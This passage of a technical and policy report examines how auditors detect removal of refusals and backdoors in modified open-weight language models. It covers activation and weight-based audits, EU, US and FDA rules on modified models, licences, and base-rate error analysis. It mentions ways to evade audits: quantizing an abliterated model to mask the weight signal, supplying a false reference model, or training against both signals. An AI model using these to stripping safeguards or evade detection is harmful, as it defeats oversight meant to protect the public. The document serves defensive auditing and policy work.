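Each of the *t* directions has a minimum and a maximum, so there are 2*t* records an input could break. If the inputs are all of the same kind, the *n*th input has a 1/*n* chance of breaking any given record, so the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the auditor would need about 256,000 normal inputs to guarantee a rate below 1%. The actual rate can be lower, because one unusual input may break several records at once.

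Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, which complied with harmful requests when a secret trigger appeared. In eight of the nine, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of replies to triggered prompts, with false alarms on under 1% of normal conversations. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in normal conversations. The method was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of replies about that subject.

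WeightWatch detects unusual inputs but doesn't decide whether a model has been tampered with. Harmless fine-tuning also produces top directions. In three popular chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions related to emoji, school mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

### Hurtado's two-signal audit

Hurtado turns these two kinds of evidence into a verdict on the whole model. The first signal, the activation gap, compares how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are in the candidate and in the reference model:

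ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference),

where gap(*M*) is the average, over the middle third of the layers, of

(average harmful activation − average harmless activation)ᵀ*u*.

The directions *u* always come from the reference model. An intact copy has a ρ near 1, and ρ falls towards 0 as the refusal signal disappears. A rotation also lowers ρ. If the candidate's activations are as far apart as before but the direction between them has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the old one, ρ is 0.7.

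The second signal is the share of the weight change that lies in its largest term,

*E*₁ = *s*₁² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …),

averaged over the same two kinds of matrix that WeightWatch uses, again in the middle layers. It is 1 for a pure rank-one edit. For rounding errors in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it is only about 0.001, because they have no dominant direction.

Hurtado puts the two signals on a common scale by subtracting each one's average across a set of models and dividing by its standard deviation. The final score is

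*z*(−ρ) + *z*(*E*₁),

so a low gap and a concentrated weight change both count as evidence of refusal removal.

The test set contained 57 public models with their refusals removed and 37 harmless derivatives (26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two general instruction-tuned models). They came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen refusal-removed model scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. The AUROC was 0.84 for the gap alone and 0.90 for the weight signal alone. At the best cutoff, the audit correctly flagged 53 of the 57 refusal-removed models and wrongly flagged five of the 37 harmless ones.

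Hurtado also set the cutoff without using one family and tested the audit on that family. The audit caught 90% of the refusal-removed models and flagged 11% of the harmless ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.89. On a hub where most uploads are harmless, an 11% false-alarm rate could mean that most flags are wrong. In the same test, Messenger's first tier caught 35% of the refusal-removed models, and Hurtado's version of the second tier caught 42%.

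These figures probably overstate how well the audit works. Hurtado used a language model to judge which checkpoints were uncensored, and excluded 14 whose labels suggested they were uncensored but which the judge found still refused. Many of those models had presumably been edited without much effect, and their internal signs are the most likely to differ from their behaviour. The harmless set also contained no quantized copies, although these are among the most common derivatives on public hubs. The audit also needs a genuine reference model, and Hurtado shows that an attacker can evade the audit by supplying a false one or by training against both signals.

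### What each signal misses

The activation gap is measured along one direction per layer, so it can miss edits that remove refusal along several. Heretic, the popular one-command tool, makes some edits of this kind. The gap also works poorly on reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. Hurtado measures the gap at the end of the prompt, but whether these models refuse may be determined only after they start writing. In both cases, the weight change can still be concentrated in a few directions, so *E*₁ stays high.

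The weight signal has the opposite weakness, because it measures only how concentrated a change is. A rank-one adapter that improves a model's French gives *E*₁ = 1 in every matrix it alters, however small the change. When Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, its refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, but *E*₁ was still 1.0. The formula implies this result, since Δ and −Δ have the same singular values. Hurtado also removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The model kept refusing and its gap stayed at 0.99, but *E*₁ was again 1.0.

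The audit flagged merges more often (two of nine) than fine-tunes (three of 26). Hurtado attributes this to merges being the most aggressive of the harmless low-rank edits. Averaging models can also rotate the refusal direction and so lower ρ, which may contribute to the difference. But with only nine merges, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Quantizing an abliterated model could hide the edit from the weight signal. By the earlier estimates, abliteration moves a matrix by about 1.6% of its norm and 4-bit rounding by about 12%. If an auditor compares a 4-bit copy of an abliterated model with the original release, the abliteration accounts for only

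1.6² / (1.6² + 12²) ≈ 0.02

of the squared change, so *E*₁ falls from 1 to about 0.02. The gap would probably still reveal the missing refusals, but the audit would have lost the signal that catches Heretic's harder cases. This matters in practice because two thirds of the repositories that Garcia and colleagues found were compressed copies of models with their refusals removed. The size of the largest term, *s*₁, which is the spectral norm of the change, would be more useful here than its share of the total.

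### How far ordinary changes rotate the direction

A cutoff on the cosine has to allow for the rotation that harmless changes cause. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, measured this rotation because they wanted to identify a model's parent from its refusal direction. They averaged the direction over many layers and compared popular derivatives of seven models with the originals.

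| Modification | Cosine with the parent |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tune | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merge | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Refusal removal | About 0.5 |

Independently trained models had cosines near zero, so the method identified the right parent for all 76 derivatives in one test. It would be less reliable as a test for tampering. A cutoff of 0.8 would reject the merges of all seven models. A cutoff of 0.6 would separate the rows of this table, but of the two abliterated models that Messenger measured across layers, it would reject the Llama model (average cosine 0.45) and accept the Gemma model (0.84).

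Pruning rotates the refusal direction further. Xu and Sheng found a cosine of 0.30 between the directions in a pruned Llama and a 4-bit copy of the same original. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found cosines between 0.34 and 0.90 for pruned models and at least 0.99 for quantized ones. They argue that this rotation explains why pruned models tend to be less safe.

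Chhabra and Khalili's own results show that a change in the refusal direction is only loosely related to a change in compliance with harmful requests. In two pruned copies of Llama 2, the direction had almost the same cosine with the original model's, 0.35 and 0.34. Yet the first copy complied with 17% of plain harmful requests and the second with 60%, compared with 16% for the original. The low cosines may also be partly an artefact, because they chose the most effective direction for each model separately, and in these two copies it came from a different layer and token than in the original.

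Fine-tuning shifts the refusal direction more gradually. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction during ordinary instruction training and found that it moved in every model tested, with the largest shift early in training. A check that rejected any rotation would therefore reject almost every fine-tune.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

The largest study of harmless fine-tuning suggests that auditors also need to specify where in the prompt they take the measurement. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points.

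Chat software adds a few standard tokens to the end of each request to prompt the model to begin its reply. Cao and colleagues measured the activations at the last token of the request and at the last of these added tokens. At each position, they computed a direction from the original model and checked how well it still separated harmful from harmless requests in the fine-tuned versions.

At the end of the request, the typical fine-tune kept all of the original separation, whether or not its refusals had weakened. Just before the reply, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 43%, while the others kept 88%. The fine-tuned models apparently still detected harmful requests, but this no longer led as reliably to a refusal.

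This may help explain the DarkIdol result. Messenger describes reading the final token of the prompt, and the published example code passes the prompt without the added tokens. If the 14 scans worked the same way, they took their measurements at the position where Cao and colleagues found that the separation survives. A scan just before the reply might have shown a change, but nobody seems to have tried it on DarkIdol.

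Measuring at the later position would make the definition more useful, but a universal cutoff would still be difficult to set. Cao and colleagues used a trained classifier instead of the simple direction and found that, within each model, every fine-tune that weakened refusals kept less separation than every fine-tune that didn't. But the levels overlapped across models. Versions of the largest Qwen model with weakened refusals kept 57% to 76%, while five Gemma versions whose compliance had risen by at most eight points kept only 42% to 50%. Some of the loss at this position is also unrelated to safety, since a classifier for the length of the request got worse there after every fine-tune.

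### A proxy for lost safety or the mechanism itself

An internal test could be a quick estimate of how the model will behave, in which case it is wrong whenever it disagrees with a good behavioural test. Or tampering could be defined by the mechanism behind refusal, so that a change to that mechanism counts as tampering regardless of how the model behaves.

Under the second reading, the scanner was right to pass DarkIdol, which complies with nearly every request, because the model's measured structure is intact. The pruned Llama 2 would count as tampered with, even though it refuses as often as the original. Few people who want an integrity check would accept either result.

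A better argument for protecting the mechanism starts from Bakman and colleagues' finding that two models can behave alike until a little more training makes one of them misaligned. Damage to the internal structure could be an early warning of this, which no test of current replies can provide. But an auditor would first have to show that the change makes the model more fragile, and a rotated direction alone is not enough to show that.

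*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample, a defence against abliteration that trains a model to reduce the separation along the refusal direction, with extra training terms that preserve its refusals and its ordinary answers. The defence minimises half the square of Messenger's separation score, which leaves little separation for abliteration to use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of an abliterated Qwen2.5-7B was 0.80 without the defence and 0.05 with it. A derivative hardened in this way would probably fail any test for collapsed separation, although it is harder to abliterate than the original. If the publisher hardened the model before release, the reference gap would be small, and dividing by it would make ρ unreliable.

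Causal tests would come closer to checking the mechanism. An auditor could erase the reference model's refusal direction while the derivative runs and see whether its refusals disappear, then add the direction and see whether the derivative refuses harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili ran both tests on pruned models, using the new directions they found there, and both interventions worked. By that standard, the pruned models kept the refusal mechanism, but its direction had changed. A model hardened with *INSEP* would fail the first test because its refusals are designed to survive the erasure.

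For most purposes, the internal signs are better used as a proxy for behaviour. Hurtado in effect treats them this way, since the audit's accuracy is its agreement with labels based on behaviour. A platform could use a scan to decide which uploads to test first, and base the verdict on the behavioural test. Messenger recommends a similar arrangement, and advises also testing the behaviour of models that pass the scan.

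### Applying the definition to the six copies

The hobbyist's 4-bit copy should pass the scan easily, because its direction and separation hardly change and its weight change is spread over thousands of directions. But a quantized copy could plausibly pass the scan and still fail a behavioural test. Kadadekar measured large losses of refusal in some AWQ copies, while Chhabra and Khalili found a cosine of at least 0.99 for the AWQ copies they examined, although these were different models.

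The abliterated model would probably fail Hurtado's audit, which detected 93% of such models. Messenger's tiers would detect it if its maker used the standard edit on a Llama model, but might miss it if its maker used a method like the one used on Gemma.

The verdict on the retailer's model depends on the training data and on where the auditor measures. Cao and colleagues trained two copies of the same Llama model with the same adapter settings, one on general instructions and the other on school mathematics problems. The copy trained on general instructions began to explain how to rob a bank, while the copy trained on mathematics still refused. An auditor measuring just before the reply would probably distinguish between these two kinds of change in the retailer's model, but one measuring at the end of the request would accept both.

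The merged model is the most likely false alarm. If it resembles the merges that Xu and Sheng tested, its cosine is below Messenger's cutoff of 0.8, even if it refuses everything its parents refuse.

The school's stricter model might pass or fail Hurtado's audit, because extra training to refuse could widen the gap, which lowers the score, while a concentrated weight change raises the score. Hurtado's harmless set contained no such models. Messenger's second tier could reject the model for becoming safer, because it limits changes in separation to 20% in either direction.

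The hospital's model could fail the scan for reasons unrelated to the questions it now answers. Xu and Sheng tested a medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, and its cosine with a 4-bit copy of the original was 0.73. The scan might also miss the new clinical answers entirely, because its harmful prompts are mostly about topics like weapons, fraud and malware. The auditor could add pairs of medical prompts, and the gap for those would presumably shrink. This would confirm that the hospital had changed how the model treats clinical questions, which the publisher already knows because it agreed to the change.

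## How law and regulation draw the line between a modified model and a new one

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with modified AI through product law, where a large enough change to a product creates a new one, and whoever made the change takes on a manufacturer's legal duties. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies this idea separately to AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and to general-purpose models, such as the chat model in the six test cases.

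### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the Act's term is "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains the definition in Article 3(23). A change to a system already on the market or in use qualifies if

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements, and
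- it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the purpose covered by the assessment.

Somebody who makes such a change to another company's system becomes the provider of a new system, which needs a new assessment.

The distinction between a modified product and a new one comes from product-safety law. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules, a modified product counts as new if it meets three conditions: its performance, purpose or type has changed in an unforeseen way; the hazard is different or the risk is higher; and somebody then supplies it or puts it into use. Abliteration would probably meet this standard, because it raises the risk.

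The AI Act's version doesn't apply to most of the six copies, because a general chat model has no assessed purpose to depart from. A company can still bring such a model under the high-risk rules by using it for a high-risk purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool that sends CVs and a prompt template to a general-purpose model through an API, and becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. The hospital could likewise become a provider by turning its chat model into a regulated medical device, whether or not it had fine-tuned the model.

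Schnurr also describes a retailer that lowers the shortlisting cut-off in its hiring software through the vendor's settings page. This may change the risk to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr suggests that official guidance list the kinds of change that can affect compliance, including replacing guardrails and altering safety thresholds. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the term in June 2026.

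The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The Act mentions that people may modify general-purpose models into new ones, but it doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, fill the gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). As an indicative test of this, the Commission uses the amount of computation:

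*C*_mod > *C*_orig / 3,

where *C*_mod is the number of arithmetic operations used for the modification and *C*_orig is the number used to train the original model. If the modifier does not know *C*_orig and can't estimate it, a fixed number replaces it: 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

An earlier draft was stricter for large models. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives the draft's threshold as about 3 × 10²¹ operations, regardless of the original model's size. The Commission switched to a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation.

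The one-third figure seems unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

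The test applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. If a provider removed the refusals from its own model, the result would legally be the same model. The test also compares each modification separately with the original, so four successive modifiers could each use 30% of the original computation, and together exceed it, without any of them crossing the threshold.

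### The compute test on the six copies

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token of training data. If the publisher trained its eight-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³. The table gives rough estimates for the six modifications, based on illustrative amounts of data.

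| Copy | Work involved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's 4-bit copy | Rounding each weight once | 10¹¹ |
| Retailer's fine-tune | 5,000 transcripts of 500 tokens, three passes | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Abliterated model | Running 512 prompts of 50 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Developer's merge | Averaging two sets of weights | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| School's stricter model | 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, three passes | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
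| Hospital's model | 50,000 answers of 500 tokens, three passes | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

None of the six modifiers becomes a provider under this test, although a file hash rejects all six copies. The hospital comes closest, but it would need nearly 70,000 times as much computation to reach the threshold. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could do the computation for abliteration in about one second but would need about 170,000 hours to reach the threshold.

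Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because any limit low enough to cover abliteration would also cover the retailer, the school and the hospital, which all used more computation. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, notes that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Computation is therefore a better guide to what a modifier may have added than to what they have removed.

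Defenders of the rule can reply that its purpose is to allocate duties, not to detect harm. For most models, a modifier who becomes a provider takes on paperwork and has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of openly licensed models without systemic risk are exempt from the technical documentation. Abliteration uses no training data, so treating someone who abliterates a model as a provider would tell the public almost nothing about the missing refusals. The rule also spares thousands of hobbyists from duties that the Commission wrote with large companies in mind.

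That reply is convincing for an eight-billion-weight model but less so for the most advanced models. Their providers have to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks, and refusals can be one way to reduce those risks. Under the Commission's own principle, a significant change in systemic risk is a reason to treat the modifier as a provider. Removing an advanced model's refusals could cause such a change with very little computation, so the indicative test can miss a modification that the principle was meant to cover. The guidelines also call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission might be able to act, though its FAQ suggests that it would rarely do so.

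The duties might instead fall on the original provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Public hubs already host many uncensored copies, so refusal removal is foreseeable, and a provider releasing the weights of an advanced model should arguably include it in the risk assessment.

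EU law now has one rule that depends directly on safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems placed on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such output, and Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* says this extends to providers of general-purpose generative AI. A company that removed these protections from an image generator and marketed the result could break the law even if the change took very little computation.

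### Classing a model as new by its behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed comparing behaviour instead, in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study is advice from outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position. They describe two direct measures and leave the threshold for each to policymakers.

The measure they prefer compares capability profiles. An evaluator estimates the level of difficulty that each model can handle in four cognitive domains, then adds up the differences:

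*d* = |*C*₁ − *C*₁′| + |*C*₂ − *C*₂′| + |*C*₃ − *C*₃′| + |*C*₄ − *C*₄′|,

where the *C*ᵢ are the original's levels and the *C*ᵢ′ are the modified model's. If *d* exceeds the threshold, the model may count as new. The sum has a useful property for models modified several times. If each modification pushes a given capability in the same direction as the last, the distances for the separate steps add up exactly to the distance from the original.

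This measure suits a law about general-purpose capability, but it could rank the two clearest test cases in the wrong order. An abliterated model that has kept its skills would have a *d* near zero, while a 4-bit copy that has become slightly worse at difficult problems would have a larger one. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave this for future work. Such a profile would resemble the compliance rates already used to define lost safe behaviour.

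The other measure, called CAPA, compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the average chance that the two models choose the same option when each samples an option from its own probabilities. The correction *c*_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that give the correct options the same average probabilities as these two. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show.

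With this formula, even an exact copy can score 0. Suppose that on every four-option question a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and each wrong answer 0.1. For two identical copies,

*c*_obs = 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 and *c*_exp = 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52,

so κ is 0. A regulator who treated every low score as a sign of a new model would misclassify an unmodified file. Counting only each model's chosen answer would fix this, since identical copies would then score 1, but Pacchiardi and colleagues report that this version predicts the effects of differences between models less well. The regulator could instead use the original's score against itself as the baseline.

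Testing every derivative would be expensive, so the study also considers proxies such as cost, computation, data and the number of bits per weight. It proposes experiments to find which of these predict a change in capabilities, for instance by quantizing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits. Bit width may predict lost ability reasonably well, but it would be a poor proxy for lost refusals, because Kadadekar found very different refusal rates among 4-bit copies made with different recipes.

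### Compute thresholds and modification in US state law

California nearly adopted a broader definition than the EU's. SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated "covered models", which initially meant those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A "covered model derivative" included an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, and a copy changed after training by any means other than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy would also have been a derivative, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, in which case it would have been a covered model in its own right.

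That threshold is 30% of 10²⁶, so for a model just large enough to be covered it is close to the EU's one third. The important difference is that, below the threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harms such as mass-casualty weapons. An abliterated copy of a covered model would therefore have remained partly the original developer's responsibility. Critics objected that nobody can control what strangers do with published weights. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

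California's later law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it counts the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards the total. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the law does not define that phrase. These duties apply to developers that have used this much computation themselves, so they exclude anyone who only abliterates a downloaded model.

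As enacted, Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI defined modification as any deliberate change to an AI system that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Legislators later postponed the law's start. The definition depends on a change's effect rather than its size, so a tiny edit could meet it. But it covers only one kind of harm. A change that made a model explain how to build a bomb would not count if it created no new risk of discrimination.

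### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve changes to a device in advance. Normally, the maker of an AI device needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since Congress amended the law in December 2022, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without applying again.

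The FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

1. a description of the planned modifications, which should be few and specific
2. a protocol stating how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the results it must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other.

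Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan might require every version to detect at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raise false alarms on at most 10% of the healthy scans. The maker can release any version that meets both limits to hospitals, but not one that detects only 90% of strokes, even if the maker followed the retraining procedure exactly.

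In the notation used for tolerances, the plan defines an admissible set

*A*(*W*₀) = {*W* : *W* = *T*(*W*₀; *D*) for a planned method *T* and permitted data *D*, and *sⱼ*(*W*) ≥ *cⱼ* for every test *j*},

where *sⱼ* is the score on a test and *cⱼ* is the lowest acceptable score. A modified version must come from an approved method and also perform well enough. This is stricter than a rule about either the method or the results alone.

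The AI Act has a similar provision. Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate, before release, how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. A change control plan does not require this calculation, because the maker tests each version after producing it.

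A publisher of open weights could write a comparable plan before release. The plan would list a few permitted quantization recipes and kinds of fine-tuning, and set a refusal test that every modified model must pass. It would not cover abliteration, which is not on the list. The retailer's fine-tuning might be on the list, but the model would fail the test if it had lost too many refusals.

The main difficulty with applying such a plan to an open-weight model is that no single party would carry it out. A medical device has one maker, which runs the tests, keeps the records and answers to the FDA if it departs from the protocol. The people who modify an open-weight model are mostly strangers to its publisher, and a verifier would need signed records, or would have to repeat the tests, to know whether they had followed the plan. The FDA also prefers a few specific changes to a device with a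 defined use, which is hard to reconcile with a public hub where people adapt one model to hundreds of purposes.

Even an approved change can cause problems outside the product that was tested. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm levels on the ward. The first system's maker updates it under an approved plan, which improves its predictions for elderly patients. The other two may then perform worse, because their makers validated them with the old scores. A permitted change to a language model could similarly make an adapter or safety filter tuned to the original work less well.

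### What licences say about removing safeguards

A licence can forbid refusal removal without new legislation. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 prohibits any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Google's terms for Gemma 3 prohibit attempts to override or circumvent safety filters, and apply to derivatives as well as the original model. Models under the Apache 2.0 licence carry no such restriction.

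Under the 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License, a user's rights end automatically if the user bypasses, disables or weakens a safety guardrail without adding a substantially similar one that suits the intended use. Unlike Meta's wording, this does not mention intent. If refusals trained into the weights count as a guardrail, the retailer could lose its licence by accident, though it would probably keep it under Meta's terms. The hospital could keep its rights by replacing the lost refusals with a login that admits only clinical staff, if NVIDIA or a court accepted that as similar enough.

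These clauses may conflict with the EU's idea of an open-source licence, which providers need to qualify for the documentation exemptions. The Commission's guidelines require that anyone be free to modify the model without payment or other restrictions. They allow proportionate safety terms that restrict its use in dangerous applications, but they do not expressly allow a ban on a kind of modification. A publisher could reduce the legal risk by prohibiting harmful uses instead of modifications, but its licence would then no longer forbid abliteration itself.

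## False alarms, misses and base rates

A platform can enforce a ban on removing safeguards only if it can tell which uploads have lost them. Most available tests produce a score, such as a compliance rate, a distance or the combined score in Hurtado's audit, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a model counts as tampered. The scores of harmless and tampered models overlap, so every threshold produces false alarms, misses or both.

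### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a check flags every model whose score is above a threshold. Let *d* be its detection rate, the share of tampered models that it flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless models that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. The ROC curve plots *d* against *f* for every possible threshold. A check that guesses at random gives the diagonal line *d* = *f*, while a perfect check reaches the corner where *d* is 1 and *f* is 0. The AUROC of Hurtado's audit, 0.95, is the area under its ROC curve, so it summarises the audit's performance across all thresholds.

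To choose one, Hurtado used Youden's J, a common rule in medical testing. It picks the threshold with the largest value of

*J* = *d* − *f*,

which is the point where the curve is highest above the diagonal. On the audit's own test set, this gave a detection rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the rule gives the two kinds of error equal weight only when half the population has the condition, although *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes the weighting as equal. If 100 of 10,000 uploads have had their refusals removed, one percentage point of *d* is one model, but one percentage point of *f* is 99 models. Since *J* counts these points equally, it gives a miss 99 times the weight of a false alarm. In Hurtado's test set, which had 57 tampered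 models and 37 harmless ones, a miss had only about two thirds the weight of a false alarm. A platform that copied the threshold would therefore adopt a very different trade-off between the two errors.

The alternative is to state the costs. If *P* is the share of uploads that somebody has tampered with, *C*ₘ the cost of a miss and *C*_f the cost of a false alarm, the average cost per upload is

*C*ₘ*P*(1 − *d*) + *C*_f(1 − *P*)*f*.

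The threshold that minimises this also maximises a weighted version of Youden's J,

*d* − *Rf*, where *R* = (*C*_f/*C*ₘ) × (1 − *P*)/*P*.

*Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* gives an equivalent formula. Using it requires a judgement of how many times worse one error is than the other, but not of how bad either is in absolute terms.

The table applies this rule to a hypothetical check with the same AUROC as Hurtado's audit, assuming the scores of harmless and tampered models follow bell curves of equal width. It covers 10,000 uploads, 100 of which have had their refusals removed.

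| A miss is as bad as | Tampered models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 21 | 8 | 72% |
| 10 false alarms | 57 | 157 | 27% |
| 99 false alarms (Youden's J) | 88 | 1,212 | 7% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 98 | 4,286 | 2% |

The check and the uploads are the same in every row, but the number of models rejected ranges from 29 to 4,384 depending on the threshold. A specification that names a test without setting its threshold therefore does not settle what counts as tampering. For Hurtado's audit, the specification must also name the set of models used to put the two signals on a common scale, because changing that set can change a model's verdict even if the model and the threshold stay the same.

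### How many flags are correct

On Hurtado's test set, 53 of the audit's 58 flags were correct, or 91%. That share depends on how many of the tested models were tampered with, because

share of correct flags = *dP* / (*dP* + *f*(1 − *P*)).

For model families that Hurtado left out when setting the threshold, the detection rate was 0.90 and the false-alarm rate was 0.11. Suppose one upload in 100 has had its refusals removed. Out of 10,000 uploads, the audit flags 90 of the 100 tampered models and 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If one upload in ten has had its refusals removed, about 48% of the flags are correct.

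The false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.22. If one upload in 100 has been tampered with, about 23% of flags would be correct at the lower end of that interval and about 4% at the upper end.

An audit can be useful even if about 92% of its flags are false alarms. Reviewers who checked only the 1,179 flagged models would find 90 of the 100 tampered ones, and an unflagged model would have only about a 0.1% chance of having been tampered with.

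Computer security has had this problem for decades. Intrusion detectors look for rare attacks among mostly normal activity, and Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most detectors based on machine learning still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rates as low as one in a thousand a rare exception.

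If one upload in 100 were tampered with, Hurtado's audit would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half its flags to be correct. A test on 37 harmless models is too small to show a rate that low. Even if the audit had flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 8%, and then only about a tenth of the flags would be correct. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.9%, an auditor would need to test about 330 harmless models with no false alarms.

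### The base rate on public hubs

One in 100 is a reasonable guess for Hugging Face as a whole. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* identified 12,182 repositories of models with their refusals removed. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, counted 2,556,240 model repositories in total on 3 February 2026, so the share was about 0.5%. People uploaded between 879 and 1,077 uncensored models a month in early 2026. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, put total uploads at over 100,000 models a month a year earlier. If that total stayed about the same, uncensored models made up roughly 1% of new uploads in early 2026.

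These totals include image classifiers, speech models and others that never refused anything, so the share among chat models must be higher. The share also varies between accounts. One large repackager had published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 (about 1.4%) were uncensored. Another repackager chose models for the uncensoring keywords in their names or descriptions. A platform could reasonably treat the same score as stronger evidence when the model came from the second account.

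But the search that produced the count of 12,182 relied heavily on such keywords, and a platform can find a model with "abliterated" in its name without an audit. The audit would be most useful for models whose uploaders don't mention the change, and there seems to be no published estimate of how many exist.

The base rate also depends on how tampering is defined. If the definition includes accidental loss of refusals, tampering could be much more common than these counts suggest. Cao and colleagues examined 138 harmless fine-tunes, which were not a random sample of uploads, and found that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them.

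### Which harmless models are in the test

A false-alarm rate is an average over different kinds of harmless modification,

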